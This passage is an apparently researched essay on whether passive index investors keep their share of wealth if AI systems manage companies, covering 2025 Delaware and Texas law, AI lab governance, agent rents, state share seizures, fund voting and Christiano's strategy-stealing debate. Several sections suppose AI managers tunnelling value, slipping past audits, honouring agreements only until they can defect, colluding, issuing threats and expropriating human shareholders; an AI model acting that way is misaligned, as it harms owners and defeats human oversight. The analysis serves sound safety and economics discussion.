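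An index fund that buys shares in a market that protects shareholders badly doesn't necessarily lose money, because the expected theft has already lowered the price. The losses fall on people who owned the shares before the protection weakened. Humans already own nearly all companies, so if AI managers became a risk to shareholders, humans would bear the loss as existing owners and wouldn't get the discount that later buyers get.

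### Delaware and Texas in 2025

About two thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, are incorporated in Delaware. The state's legislature changed their shareholders' rights in March 2025 by passing Senate Bill 21. Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, explain that courts can no longer block or award damages over a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder if either a committee with at least two disinterested directors or a majority of the disinterested minority shareholders approves it.

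Previously a controlling shareholder needed both checks to escape a full court review of a deal's fairness. Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* notes that both are still required only for deals that take a company private. So the law keeps its strictest test for the buyouts that would harm a passive holder most. For other deals the change could matter a lot. If each check independently let through one in five bad deals, the two together would let through one in 25. A controlling shareholder who can choose the more lenient check would get at least one in five through.

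The case that tested the law concerned a related-party deal like the data centre deal. A shareholder of Clearway Energy claimed that the company had overpaid its majority owner for an asset connected to an Idaho wind project. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law, including its application to past deals. Bookout and colleagues report that the court held that the shareholder had no property right in the "anticipated continuance of the existing law". So someone who buys a share today to hold for fifty years can't count on today's protections.

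Supporters of the law have a reasonable case. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents it as restoring predictability after rulings such as *In re Match Group*, which had extended fairness reviews to more deals. Shareholder suits can also waste shareholders' money. In 2014 they followed 93% of US mergers worth over $100 million, according to Cornerstone Research, and most of the suits that settled produced extra disclosure and lawyers' fees rather than a higher price. But companies were also threatening to leave Delaware, which gets more than a fifth of its state revenue from corporate fees. Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, link the ruling to worries about this "DExit".

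Tesla was the most prominent company to leave. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had sued over an earlier pay award to Musk. A Delaware judge cancelled the award, then worth about $56 billion, in January 2024, and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. Tesla moved to Texas in June 2024, after the first ruling. In May 2025, Texas let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the company, for shareholders to sue on its behalf. Tesla adopted the 3% limit within days, so a shareholder like Tornetta would now need more than $30 billion of stock to bring such a suit.

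Vanguard and BlackRock, the largest managers of index funds, each hold over 3% of Tesla, so they could sue on behalf of all shareholders, but they are unlikely to. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) found that the three biggest index managers avoided leading class actions over securities fraud, even when their funds had lost a lot of money. A manager that sued would pay the full legal bill, while rival funds would get most of the benefit.

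### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

The leading AI companies have added control arrangements meant to protect the public from the company, rather than shareholders from insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

OpenAI began as a charity. In 2019 it created a business that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the charity. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them, with a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold. It can also appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests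 when deciding questions of safety and security.

Under a plan Anthropic published in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. In late 2026 OpenAI's shares were still privately held, while index funds were starting to buy Anthropic's. Probably few of those funds' owners have compared the two companies' charters.

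These arrangements are consistent with the pro-rata claim. If the directors delay a product for safety reasons, every share, including the OpenAI Foundation's, loses the same percentage of its value. A passive holder's part of the company stays constant, though the company may become a smaller part of the economy. Trustees without shares have less to gain from tunnelling than a founder does, but also less reason to care about profits.

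These legal protections are less certain to hold in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the employees, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days.

### What changes when the managers are AI systems?

Economists call an owner who delegates work a principal and whoever does the work an agent. An agent who knows more than the principal can usually keep some of the gains. Whatever the agent keeps beyond what it takes to get the work done is the agent's rent.

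Suppose a manager can secretly earn 10 by approving a deal that costs the company 200. An audit detects the deal in time to stop it with probability *p*, and the manager then loses the 10 and also a bonus *b*. An honest manager gets *b*, and a dishonest one gets *b* + 10 if the audit misses the deal, so honesty pays only if

*b* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*b* + 10), or *b* ≥ 10 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The owner has to offer a bonus of about 1.1 if audits catch 90% of bad deals, 10 if they catch half, and 90 if they catch a tenth. The bonus rises as *p*, the chance of catching a bad deal, falls. If an AI system runs a company in ways no human can follow, *p* may become very small, and this is the main reason to expect AI managers to keep more than human ones do. Bruno Biais and Augustin Landier reach a similar conclusion in a model where managers' rents grow as finance becomes more complex and opaque.

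Competition between AI managers could reduce the share that managers take. A company can't copy a talented executive, but it might run a thousand copies of an AI manager and give the job to whichever accepts the least pay. An AI manager may also work without a salary. According to Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein (2005), the five best-paid executives at each US listed company together received about 10% of total company earnings in 2001–2003. A well-aligned AI manager could return most of that to shareholders. Davidson's argument that the humans who own capital will receive all the income relies on AI of this kind.

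Calling an AI system "well-aligned" doesn't specify whose instructions it follows. An AI manager that obeys a founder would carry out the data-centre deal without objecting. Insiders today need accountants, lawyers and junior managers to help them tunnel, and some of those people refuse or tell a journalist. A passive holder needs AI managers that treat all shareholders equally, which is a stricter requirement than obedience. Companies could build that requirement into their AI systems, but the insiders would decide whether to do so.

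Owners could respond with AI auditors. In the example, three independent auditors that each catch half of the bad deals would together catch 87.5%, which lowers the necessary bonus from 10 to about 1.4. If the three are copies of one model and miss the same deals, they together catch only half and the bonus stays at 10. Auditors need company records to check, and the 2025 laws also restricted shareholders' access to these. Delaware's law now mostly limits shareholders to formal records such as board minutes, and the Texas law generally excludes emails and text messages.

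Audits can protect slow owners who don't commission them, because when one shareholder stops a bad deal, all shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings. An index fund could therefore rely on other people's auditors, as it relies on other people's prices. Auditing also has the same problem of too few people doing the work, but a regulator could pay for audits or make companies pay.

#### Does economics show that the rents will be small?

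The economist Robin Hanson thinks the research on principals and agents counts against Christiano's worries. He read Christiano as predicting that AI systems would extract rents so large that people would be worse off, and saw nothing in the research to support that. He thinks most of the wealth AI creates could go to whoever owns the AI.

Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. He is concerned with the human share of wealth and influence, which falls if AI systems keep any rents at all. Larger rents make it fall faster, as in the earlier example where AI systems did all the work.

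We can't tell from the literature how large the rents will be, because economists have written hardly any models in which the agent is smarter than the principal. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if it doesn't know which one the agent took. A model like the one above therefore leaves out the possibility that the manager will think of a move the auditor has never considered.

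Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, adds that nearly all of these models assume somebody can enforce the contract. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That seems right if the failures show up early, while people can still stop, but it is less convincing if a system keeps every agreement until it no longer has to.

### What happened when states seized shares?

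Human states have broken the pro-rata claim far more thoroughly than managers have. The St Petersburg Stock Exchange closed at the start of the First World War in August 1914, reopened briefly in 1917, then stayed shut for 75 years, according to Investment Office. The Bolshevik government abolished private ownership of companies, and shareholders lost everything. Investors in China also lost everything after the Communist victory in 1949. When stock exchanges reopened there decades later, the old owners did not get their shares back.

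Histories of investment returns can easily miss this, because historians find the best records in countries whose markets survived. A sample of survivors makes shares look safer than they were, just as a list of surviving funds makes managers look more skilful. Hindsight can also bias the records of a single country. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton found in *The Worldwide Equity Premium* (2006) that a standard British index for 1919–1935 consisted of 30 companies chosen because they were large in 1935. When they corrected this, the average yearly advantage of shares over short-term government debt fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

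*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) uses share prices from 39 countries to measure the bias between markets. It reports that US share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures leave out dividends, which are a large part of the return on shares. With dividends included, Dimson and colleagues find a much smaller gap for 1900–2005, with returns of 6.5% for the US and 5.2% for the other 16 countries in their data.

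The losses look bearable for a holder of the whole world market. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarizes an early version of Goetzmann and Jorion's study. A world index that counted each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35% a year. One that included failed markets, assuming they lost half their value, returned 4.74%. Over 75 years, the second index would leave a holder with about 65% as much as the first. Much of that gap probably comes from markets that later recovered, because the first index leaves out their returns from before the interruption.

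The 17 countries studied by Dimson and colleagues made up about 90% of the world market in 1900, and their returns include the wartime losses of Germany and Japan. Even if every other market had become worthless, a world investor would have lost a tenth of their capital, or 0.1 percentage points of return a year over 106 years. Dimson and colleagues conclude that worries about failed markets are overstated. Someone who owned only Russian shares would have lost everything, which is a reason to hold the world index.

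The world stock index is less diversified now than it was in 1900. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) puts the US at 62% of the world's stock market value. If two thirds of that is in Delaware companies, Delaware's legislature sets the rules for about two fifths of the world market. The yearbook also reports that shares did better than bonds or cash in all 21 countries with continuous histories, but that sample would leave out any country where the state seized the shares, because the seizure would have interrupted its history.

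#### When the market survives but the owners don't

A stock market can also recover after its former owners have lost their shares. German shares lost 88% of their value after inflation from 1939 to 1948, then rose about 42-fold by 1959, so someone who held them throughout had roughly five times their original wealth. But the Nazi government had made Jewish owners deposit their securities and had taken many of the shares as payment for a punitive tax. The market's return doesn't reflect those families' losses, because other people owned the same shares afterwards. In Japan, the authorities broke up the large family-owned groups after the war and distributed their shares to the workforce.

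Russia's measures in 2022 were milder. Investment Officer counts that year as the second total loss in Russia's history, but the companies kept operating and Russians kept their shares. Foreign index funds couldn't sell, and index providers removed Russian companies from their indexes at a price of effectively zero. Russia then made companies pay many foreigners' dividends into restricted accounts, so what a shareholder received could depend on nationality.

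These cases are closer than 1917 to what humans should fear from AI systems. If the AI systems running an economy took shares from humans as a group, the companies would still make profits and the index would keep rising. We can learn little about that risk from a century of market returns, because they measure how shares performed regardless of who owned them.

A state that nationalizes a company can cut its shareholders off from future growth even if it compensates them fairly. When Britain nationalized its railways in 1948, it gave shareholders government-guaranteed stock that paid 3% a year. An owner who kept that stock while other people's capital grew by 10% a year would have lost half their share of wealth in about 11 years.

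### Would AI-run firms respect human property?

Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. He compares humans to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and so want neighbours who respect property. If machines use the same laws to keep the peace with each other and with humans, they would be reluctant to rob humans, because that would weaken the rules that protect their own property.

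This argument is good if nobody can easily write a rule that applies only to humans. The German and Russian cases show that states have taken one group's shares while commercial law kept working for everyone else. The other owners may even gain. If humans own 30% of every company and the companies cancel those shares, the other owners' stakes become about 43% more valuable.

The other owners might still object, for fear that they would be next. AI systems that differ greatly from one another would have more reason to fear this than copies of one system. The size of the human share also matters. Taking 30% of the world's wealth would be worth a great deal of trouble, while taking 0.01% might not be worth any, but people with only 0.01% would have very little to defend it with.

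AI-run firms may not need to break the law to take a passive holder's share. They could lobby for new laws, write contracts that people don't understand, or move their legal home to wherever insiders have the most freedom. Some companies moved their legal home in 2024 and 2025, and Delaware responded within about a year. Such moves are usually limited by a firm's need to sell new shares, because investors pay less for shares in a company that protects shareholders poorly. A firm that can fund its own growth, as the early cotton mills did, doesn't face that limit.

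Critics of Hanson's view often cite England's enclosures, in which Parliament turned common land into private property, mostly between 1760 and 1830. Farming became more productive, but many villagers lost the land they had lived off. People with a recognized legal right to the commons usually received some land in exchange, while those who had used it only by custom mostly got nothing. A shareholder is more like the first group, so the enclosures are a warning chiefly for people who depend on wages or custom rather than on a registered claim.

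Shares are registered indirectly. Most US shares are registered to Cede & Co., a nominee for the central securities depository. Brokers and banks have accounts at the depository, the index fund has an account with its bank, and the saver's broker keeps a record of the saver's fund shares. Humans could let AI systems manage every company and still check these records, which would be much less work than checking the companies. If AI systems also kept the only copies of the records, a human owner would have little evidence to show a court.

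## Does a share of wealth bring a share of influence?

Someone who owns 1% of every listed company owns 1% of the cigarette makers, the arms makers and any AI developer they consider reckless. They also help finance those companies, because keeping a 1% share means buying 1% of any new shares, whatever the company plans to do with the money. So an investor who keeps a constant share of the market this way can't choose what their capital is used for.

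Passive holders do keep the important option of selling their shares later and spending the money on whatever they have decided they want, which is the flexibility Christiano had in mind. But companies keep changing the world in the meantime, and someone who concludes after fifty years of thought that nobody should have built a particular kind of machine can't use their 1% to undo it.

Shareholders who want some say before then can vote, or they can refuse to own certain companies.

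### How do index fund managers vote?

An index fund's manager usually casts the votes that come with the shares the fund holds. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* reports that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together own roughly 20% of the US stock market. That is enough to decide many close votes, but they rarely oppose a company's management.

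Stewart (2026), in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, examined how 50 fund managers voted at large and medium-sized US companies. In the 2025 voting year, the big three backed 98.7% of management's proposals and 7.5% of shareholders' proposals. The 40 managers outside the top ten backed 28.8% of shareholders' proposals, and a comparison group of eight European managers backed 46.7%.

The big three give even less support to proposals on environmental and social issues. Vanguard supported none of the 241 it considered at US companies in 2025, according to Morrison's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). State Street supported 7% of such proposals, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *State Street Reports on 2025 Stewardship Activity* (2026). In 2025, Vanguard backed 8.6% of the candidates dissident shareholders nominated for company boards, State Street 11% and BlackRock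 14%.

BlackRock seems to side with management less often outside the US. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) covers 154,000 proposals worldwide, and BlackRock sided with management on about 88% of them. Its most common reason for opposing a director was that the board wasn't independent enough, especially in Asia, where many companies have a controlling shareholder.

BlackRock also voted on 982 shareholder proposals. It backed 87 of the 664 on corporate governance, such as one at Starbucks to remove a rule requiring more than a simple majority for some decisions. It backed one of the 318 on climate, nature and companies' effects on people. So BlackRock uses its votes to protect shareholders' rights, which helps a passive holder keep their share of a company's profits, but it hardly ever uses them to change what a company does.

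State Street doesn't support shareholder proposals that appear to impose changes to a company's strategy or operations, such as phasing out a product, according to its *Stewardship Report 2025*. A saver who wanted an AI company to abandon a dangerous product therefore could not expect State Street to vote for a proposal to do so.

### Why don't they intervene more?

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers gain too little from intervening in the companies they hold. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares for its clients and charges them 0.05% a year. If the manager spends $100,000 persuading the company to fix a problem, and the company's value rises by 1%, the clients gain $10 million but the manager's fees rise by only $5,000 a year. Rival index funds would also share the benefit, as they would with a lawsuit.

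Managers also have reasons to stay on good terms with companies, which choose the funds in their employees' retirement plans. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that each of the big three spent less than 0.2% of its fees on overseeing companies, and found that none of them had nominated directors. BlackRock still doesn't nominate directors or file shareholder proposals. It has just over 60 people overseeing companies, about one for every 200 where it votes.

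Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock (2020) reply that the largest managers have substantial incentives because they own so much. If BlackRock could raise the value of its $8.79 trillion of index holdings by 1%, a fee of 5 basis points would bring in another $44 million a year. Each argument seems right about a different kind of vote. A manager can apply a general rule, such as that directors should face election every year, to thousands of companies at little cost. It has much less reason to learn whether one company's new product is dangerous.

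Support for environmental and social proposals has fallen too fast for weak incentives to explain. BlackRock backed over 40% of them in 2021 and under 2% in 2025, according to ESG Dive, while State Street's support for sustainability proposals worldwide fell from nearly 30% to about 6%. BlackRock says many recent proposals were too prescriptive, lacked economic merit or covered things companies were already doing.

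Legal and political pressure probably contributed too. Texas and other states have sued the big three, accusing them of forming a cartel in energy markets. US rules also require more disclosure from large shareholders who try to influence control of a company, and in February 2025 regulators broadened what counts as trying to do so. Georgeson, which advises companies on shareholder votes, expects State Street's meetings with US companies to become more reactive under its 2026 policy, with the companies setting the agenda. An index manager's size gives it many votes but also makes using them riskier.

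### Can savers take their votes back?

All three managers now let some savers choose how a fund votes their part of its shares. BlackRock offers this choice for $3.96 trillion of its index holdings, and clients with $923 billion, or about 23% of that amount, use it. By early 2026, Vanguard's programme covered 32 funds with about 22 million investors and more than $3.6 trillion, according to Vanguard (2026). State Street's programme covers over 80% of the index holdings it considers eligible, worth about $1.9 trillion in early 2025, according to State Street Global Advisors.

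Few individuals have taken up the offer to choose a voting policy. ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice* reports that just over 82,000 investors took part in Vanguard's programme in 2025, about one in 600 of its 50 million investors, though most weren't yet eligible. Take-up was higher among clients who held the funds in Vanguard's own brokerage accounts, where voting was easiest. Vanguard (2025) expected participation in that group to pass 10%.

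Savers in these programmes pick a voting policy from a short menu instead of voting on each company. They also can't add proposals to the ballot, and other shareholders are submitting fewer. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counts about 789 shareholder proposals at US companies in 2026, down from 951 a year earlier. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year.

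Savers also disagree with each other. No option on Vanguard's voting menu attracted more than 35% of the savers who chose one. If a fund owns 8% of a company and its savers split their votes evenly for and against the founder, its votes cancel out. Giving votes back to savers represents their views more accurately, but it may therefore leave insiders with less organized opposition.

Capable AI could make these votes much more useful to slow owners. An assistant that knew what its owner cared about could study and vote on every proposal at 12,000 companies, which no human saver has time to do. Its votes would still have little effect at a company whose founder holds most of the votes.

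### What does it cost to exclude companies?

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders 5 a year indefinitely, and investors usually want a 5% return, so its shares are worth 100. If many investors refuse to own the company, the price might fall to 80. Anyone who buys at that price earns 6.25% a year.

In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk compared US alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar companies in other industries from 1965 to 2006. Shares in the alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies returned about 3 percentage points more a year. Pension funds and other institutions that face public scrutiny owned less of them, which fits the theory that avoidance had lowered their prices. Hong and Kacperczyk also point to the risk of lawsuits, since investors in tobacco companies would have wanted higher returns to compensate for it.

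In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi dispute the cause of the extra return. They note that the shunned companies tended to be very profitable and to invest cautiously, and that shares with those features have done well in other industries too. After they allowed for this, the extra return disappeared. If they are right, investors who avoided tobacco could have earned a similar return by buying more shares of profitable, cautious companies in other industries.

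Excluding an industry costs an investor little if the industry is small. If the excluded companies make up 5% of the market and return 3 percentage points a year more than the rest, the investor trails the market by 0.15 points a year. After a century, the investor would still have 86% of their original share.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund excludes some companies for what they make, such as tobacco and certain weapons, and others for their conduct, such as corruption or severe environmental damage. By its manager's published estimates, these exclusions lowered the return on the fund's equity index by roughly 5 basis points a year from 2006 to about 2020. The product exclusions reduced the return, while the conduct exclusions raised it slightly. At that rate, the fund would keep about 95% of its share of wealth after a century.

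But an exclusion that costs investors little may also have little effect on the company. In the example with the shunned company, the price of 80 gives other investors their higher return and also makes it harder for the company to raise money. If Blitz and Fabozzi are right that avoidance hardly changes returns, it hardly puts pressure on companies either. Berk and van Binsbergen reach a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), estimating that investors who avoid a group of companies would need to own more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise those companies' cost of capital by 1 percentage point. They recommend that such investors buy the shares and use the votes.

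Refusing to own an industry becomes expensive when that industry grows unexpectedly fast. Suppose AI-run firms start as 10% of the market and return 20% a year while all other firms return 5%. After twenty years, AI-run firms make up 62% of the market, and an investor who started with 1% of the market but refused to own those firms has 0.43%.

In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. The fund could exclude tobacco companies and still hold most of the market, but excluding companies as large as these would have made its portfolio very different from the market as a whole.

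### Which failures of strategy-stealing does passive holding avoid?

Voting and exclusion give a passive holder only a little influence over companies, but the strategy-stealing assumption is about influence over the whole future. Christiano thought the assumption wasn't strictly true, but close enough to be a useful starting point. He listed eleven ways it might fail, and several matter to someone who relies on owning shares.

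He thought the most important failure was a lack of trustworthy AI. Passive holding helps with this because an index fund can hold shares without such AI. He also worried about institutions that pursue their own aims. An index fund manager is such an institution, and although the fund's rule of tracking an index stops the manager from doing much with savers' money, it leaves the manager more freedom in how to vote their shares.

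Passive holding lets cautious investors keep their share of wealth, but it doesn't protect them from the risks that reckless investors take. Christiano worried that people who don't mind risking the world's destruction can use profitable strategies that cautious people won't copy. Suppose reckless firms earn 15% a year and cautious ones 5%, but the reckless firms have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. A passive holder owns both and keeps their share of the market however fast the reckless firms grow. But their money helps to fund the reckless firms, and they have about an even chance of dying in the catastrophe within 70 years.

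Persuasion is another partial case. If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, a rival can gain control of it by changing what the owner wants. Christiano also thought some values might be easier to spread than others, in which case people with subtler values couldn't copy a rival's campaign. The owner of an index fund makes few decisions, so a manipulator has fewer to influence. But one pitch could still convince the owner to sell everything and hand over the money.

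Owning a share of wealth doesn't protect people against threats. An AI system that needs neither food nor clean air could threaten to release a plague, and humans, who need both, couldn't make an equivalent threat. Christiano also imagined a group with 1% of resources threatening to destroy the world unless it receives half. The holders of the other 99% couldn't make a similar threat because they want the world to survive.

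AI systems might also find it easier than people do to cooperate. If their goals are simple enough to write down, several of them could agree on an exact compromise and act as a single agent. Index funds pool the money of millions of people who disagree, but this works because those people need to agree only on the fund's investment rule.

Finally, humans care about things other than the distant future. If humans own 99% of resources and devote a tenth of them to shaping the future, while unaligned AI owns 1% and devotes all of it, the AI contributes about 9% of the total effort. Passive holding doesn't prevent this, because the humans lose influence by spending on other things.

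### Can an AI system defer to people and still compete?

Wei Dai thinks there is a basic conflict between letting humans stay in charge of an AI and having that AI outcompete its rivals. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible system follows its owner's judgement even when the owner is mistaken, while an unaligned rival plans without that restriction.

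His example is a chess game against a superhuman AI. A human player may well see that the opponent is getting the better position, but that doesn't help them find a good move. They can keep up only by letting their own AI choose every move in order to win, and then they no longer make the decisions. Outside chess, people may not realize in time that a location, a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop will be valuable.

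Christiano replied that the human owner's AI can find good moves using the same methods as the rival, so it doesn't have to watch the rival and copy it. The owner only has to ask for something general, such as useful resources that stay under the owner's control. If the owner accepts that other systems are probably collecting the right things, an AI that follows the owner's wishes should collect them too. Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, because he thought people might know this in the abstract and still have no way to do it while staying in control.

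Index funds avoid this conflict within the listed market. If a listed company owns a mine that will be crucial in thirty years, the passive holder already owns part of the mine and doesn't have to understand why it matters. Other investors' research sets the price, and the fund follows a fixed rule, so the owner has no planning to supervise. But this covers only things that listed companies own. Nobody can buy 1% of every military position, political alliance or good reputation, which are the kinds of resource Wei Dai had in mind.

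### What if some values compete better than others?

Christiano's worries about trust would mostly disappear if everyone had AI systems that faithfully pursued their owners' values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that good values might still lose. He imagined "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

An AI that wants paperclips is easier to deal with than a locust-like agent, which might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip AI wants resources left over at the end, so it would prefer to avoid a wasteful race, and others could make an agreement with it. The locust-like agent has no reason to agree to slow down, and anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something can't copy its strategy without giving that up.

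Carlsmith isn't sure this will happen, because such waste may not give much of an advantage, especially if territory in space is easier to defend than to take. He also thinks a world of these agents might contain some value, since they would have to be intelligent and might be conscious. But he thinks the best futures would probably require people to stop such agents from arising or growing too powerful. That prospect also frightens him, because a government strong enough to do it could become a tyranny or stop all progress.

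A passive investor can't solve this by owning shares in locust-like companies. Suppose two listed companies each start with resources of 100. An ordinary company grows by 5% a year and pays out the rest of its profits, while a locust-like company reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After fifty years, the locust-like company controls 91% of their combined resources. Someone who owns 1% of both companies still has 1% of the total on paper. But if the locust-like company will never pay anything out, and its shareholders can't force it to, their shares in it are worth nothing to them. If a locust-like agent isn't a company with shares, they can't own any of it even on paper.

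### Why are markets kind to slow participants?

A passive holder can buy the average result of all investors' efforts because companies are divided into small, identical shares that anyone can buy at a public price and that are legally entitled to the same payout. Someone can own 1% of every company without knowing which will succeed. But no security pays the average result of an election, a persuasion campaign or a war. A party with 30% of the votes in a two-party election gets no part of the presidency. Someone can bet on the result, but winning the bet brings money and doesn't change who governs. People who stay out of an election leave the decision to those who vote, and a country that stays out of an arms race may lose what it already has.

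Some political systems come closer to giving each group influence in proportion to its votes. Under proportional representation, a party with 30% of the votes gets about 30% of the seats, though the parties with the other 70% can still pass laws without it. If officials decided elections by drawing one ballot at random, a group with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of winning each election, so it would win about 30% of them over time. Hardly anyone uses this method for important decisions.

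These contests also affect the holder's wealth, because voters and governments decide how heavily to tax shares and whether to protect them. The holder's 1% of the market therefore depends on contests in which they can't hold the average.

### Could wealthy humans hire AI help?

People who kept their share of wealth could pay capable AI systems to lobby, argue and defend them. If the best systems are for sale to everyone at the same price, slow owners can buy as much help per dollar as fast ones. Economists often model a contest by assuming that a side's chance of winning depends on what each side spends:

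chance of winning = *x*^*k* / (*x*^*k* + *y*^*k*)

Here *x* is the side's own spending, *y* is its opponent's, and *k* measures how much an advantage in spending matters. If humans spend 99 and unaligned AI spends 1, the AI has a 1% chance of winning when *k* is 1. This rises to 9% when *k* is 0.5 and falls to 0.01% when *k* is 2. So a rich majority could do better than its share of wealth suggests if large efforts are disproportionately effective. Christiano also argues that a majority can often stop a minority from doing harm without copying what it does.

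This is a good reply to the claim that slowness alone makes humans lose, but it assumes that the humans spend the 99. Each owner pays the full cost of their own contribution, while everyone on their side shares the benefit. If most owners leave the spending to others and total human spending falls to 1, the AI's chance rises to 50%. Price discovery becomes more profitable when too few people do it, but an owner who pays for everyone's defence earns no such reward. Governments can solve this with a tax, provided slow owners still have enough political influence to get it passed and spent on their defence.

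The owners would also have to trust the AI systems that lobby for them. Investors can check an index fund against its published index, but there is no such standard for an AI lobbyist. If the lobbying fails, the owners may not know whether the system was really acting in their interest.
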